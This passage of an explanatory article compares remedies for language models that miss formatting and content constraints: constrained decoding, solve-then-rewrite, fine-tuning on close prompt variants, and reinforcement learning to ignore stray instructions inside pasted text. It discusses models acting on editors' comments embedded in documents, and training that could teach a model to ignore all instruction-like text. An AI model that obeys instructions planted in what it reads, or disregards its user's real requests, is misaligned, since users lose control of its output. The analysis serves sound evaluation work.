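| Qwen3-8B | 90.5% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 61.4% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the model's freedom to concentrate on reasoning, but better formatting could explain much of them. When the prompt requested the phrase, 3.7% of Llama's answers did not comply. If the scorer marked all of those wrong, as the low JSON scores suggest, Llama was right in 85.5% of its compliant answers, slightly more than with Deco-G. The same is true of Qwen3-8B. Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly improved by more than better formatting would explain, from 85.3% to 88.6%. The table also doesn't show that Deco-G would avoid the large losses in the last column, since it did not have to produce JSON here.

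Deco-G took 1.67 times as long per token as ordinary generation, while the software that enforced the format directly took 2.64 times as long. To use Deco-G, a developer needs access to the language model's token probabilities and usually a new hidden Markov model for each language model. Deco-G takes longer when the format is complicated. It suits fixed phrases and templates, but it has no obvious way to handle a request for a funny tone.

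A simpler approach is to have the model solve the task without the added constraints, then rewrite the answer in a second pass to meet them. If *a* is the accuracy without constraints, *r* the share of correct answers that stay correct after the rewrite, and *b* the accuracy in a single pass with constraints, two passes give more correct answers when *a* × *r* is greater than *b*. For GPT-4.1 mini on the programming tasks, *a* was 77.1% and *b* was at most 62.1%, so a second pass would help if it kept at least 81% of the correct programs working.

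The second pass can introduce errors. It may change a number, drop a step in an argument or remove a qualification that made a claim true. It may even lose almost the whole answer, as Qwen2.5-7B sometimes did when it had to remove commas. The user also pays for two answers. A short program is safer for mechanical changes, such as putting single blank lines between paragraphs, because it can make them without changing the words.

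Some constraints must be applied in the first pass because they affect what the answer should contain. An explanation for children needs different examples from one for engineers, and a 150-word post needs new material to reach 400 words.

### Training on close variants

Training takes a lot of work up front but doesn't require extra attempts with every request. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 312 steps on each of two datasets. One was Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and the other was a set of new cousin prompts made from IFEval, with answers from Llama-3.3-70B that had passed a check. Training on the cousin prompts raised reliable@10 from 34.8% to more than 45% after 200 steps, while training on Alpaca slightly lowered it.

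Dong and colleagues conclude that closely related examples improve reliability more than a large amount of general data. But the related examples also came with checked answers from a much stronger model, so the two sets differed in quality as well as relevance. A fairer comparison would pair prompts unrelated to IFEval with answers from the same stronger model, checked in the same way.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the gain carries over to new constraints. The training and test prompts both came from IFEval and shared its 25 constraint types. A model that learned to count words more reliably from the training prompts might still be no better at writing every sentence as a question. Dong and colleagues removed exact matches, but a slightly reworded test prompt could have remained in the training set.

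One way to test carry-over is to train on some types of constraint and test on others. IFBench, a set of 300 prompts, suits this because it has 58 constraint types that are not in IFEval. In May 2026, Su and colleagues reported that a model's IFBench score rose from 28.6% to 29.3%, a difference of about two prompts, after they trained it to ignore stray remarks. That training was not meant to teach new constraints, so the result provides little evidence about training on cousin prompts. It does show that becoming more reliable in one respect doesn't necessarily make a model better at following unfamiliar constraints.

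### Could a model learn to ignore too much?

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples like those in DistractionIF, using a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. In this method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Each answer's score was the share of DistractionIF's five criteria that it met.

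| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and text in one message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Text first, instruction in a later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| IFEval | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| IFBench | 28.6% | 29.3% |

The largest gain, 15.5 percentage points, came with a layout that was not in the training data, so the model had learned more than how to handle one arrangement of messages. But it may not have learned to recognise new kinds of remark, because the same process generated the training and test examples from the same list of about 40 kinds.

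Training a model to ignore distracting instructions could make it ignore real ones too. IFEval and IFBench scores stayed almost the same, which suggests that the model still follows ordinary requests. But in those tests the user states the constraints directly, usually with no document to confuse them with. The risk is greatest when a real request appears beside or inside pasted text, such as "please keep my headings" at the end of a draft.

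The training did not require the model to work out who was speaking. Every example contained three remarks, and ignoring all three was always correct, so a model that learned to disregard anything resembling an instruction near a pasted text would have received just as much reward. Such a model could do especially badly as an agent, because agents sometimes have to act on a note in a file, such as one giving the setting that a project's tests require.

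A safer training set would contain pairs of examples in which the same sentence, such as a request for plain text, comes from different sources. The model should ignore the sentence when it appears in an editor's comment and follow it when it comes from the user. After such training, the model should follow fewer of the editor's comments but just as many of the user's requests.

### Choosing a remedy

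A developer can first measure how often the failure happens by running the same prompt ten times with the added constraint and ten times without it. If the model fails equally often in both conditions, removing the constraint won't help. If it sometimes succeeds with the constraint, more attempts may be enough, provided a checker can recognise success. If it never succeeds, the developer needs to change the procedure or the model.

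The table matches common failures with the remedy that seems most likely to help. Researchers tested these remedies on different models and tasks, so some matches are based on how the remedy works rather than on a direct comparison.

| Failure | Remedy to try first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The post is sometimes shorter than 400 words | Several attempts | A checker for every constraint the user stated |
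| A required closing phrase is missing after a long answer | A reminder at the end of the prompt | One extra sentence |
| The answer is right but in the wrong format | A formatting program, or software that enforces the format | A format that code can produce |
| The model solves a problem only when there are no added constraints | Solving first, then formatting | A check that the second pass kept the solution |
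| A ban on commas makes an explanation too thin | A full answer first, then a rewrite | An instruction to keep all the content |
| The model acts on an editor's comment | Training with matched pairs | Cases where the model should follow the same words |
| The model fails a type of constraint almost every time | Training on that type, or another model | New examples that the test does not contain |
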